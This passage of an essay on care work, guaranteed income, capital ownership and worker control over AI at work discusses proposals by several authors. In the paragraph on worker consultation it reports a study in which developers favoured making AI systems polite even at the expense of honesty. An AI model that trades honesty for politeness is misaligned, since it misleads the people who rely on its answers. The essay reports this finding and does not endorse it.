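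Althorpe and Finneron-Burns suggest that the state might require everyone to do a fair share of care, either at home or for strangers. They argue that men who refuse would be free-riding on women's work. Their complaint is fair, but their remedy resembles a small version of Bellamy's industrial army and has the same drawback. They admit that some conscripts would be bad at caring or uninterested in it. This is a serious objection by the test that protects the surgeon's patients, because the old man would suffer if his carer didn't want to be there.

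A guaranteed income offers a gentler remedy for paid care. If carers could afford to leave, their employers would have to attract them with better pay or shorter hours. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think this would help most where people do care work because they have few other ways to earn a living, as many migrants do. It would help less within families, because a mother whose partner won't do his share can't quit caring for her child as she could quit a job.

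### Being able to say no

Work is voluntary only if people can refuse it and still live decently. Job satisfaction is a poor test of this because, as Spencer points out, a worker may say she is satisfied with a bad job when she is comparing it with unemployment. A better test is what would happen to her if she left.

An unconditional income helps even people who keep their jobs. Korinek and Juelfs explain that when some people use the payments to work less, labour becomes scarcer, so wages rise and the remaining workers can insist on better conditions. But this works only while employers need workers. If machines can do every job, a strike costs an employer nothing, and people lose their bargaining power just as they come to depend entirely on the payments.

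They would then depend on whoever made the payments. A participation income gives officials particular power, since they could stop counting a poet's work as a contribution because she criticised the council. An unconditional income leaves officials less to decide, but a later government could still cut it. Korinek and Juelfs mention widespread ownership of capital as another way to support people without wages. At a return of 4%, each adult in the invented town would need shares worth 300,000 to receive 12,000 a year. A shareholder's legal claim doesn't depend on anyone's approval of how she spends her days. But unless the law prevented it, she could sell her shares in a bad year and have no income in the next.

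Workers also need some say in how AI is designed and used. Ranjit and colleagues observe that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to automate, often before workers can object. Developers don't necessarily know what workers want. In the study, workers preferred AI systems to be straightforward, while developers leaned towards making them polite even at the expense of honesty. The ratings differed by an average of 1.6 points on the five-point scale, far more than any difference between exposed and unexposed tasks. Ranjit and colleagues recommend that employers consult workers formally, bargain with unions over AI and give workers' representatives access to information about how the systems evaluate people.

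Spencer goes further and wants workers to own and control more of the technology they use, though he admits this is unlikely to happen soon. Such control would protect the art director who wants to draw her own first sketch. It would be dangerous in the operating theatre, where surgeons could vote to keep out a machine that injured half as many patients as they do, so patients would need a say there too. A guaranteed income for life would at least give surgeons one less reason to vote against the machine.
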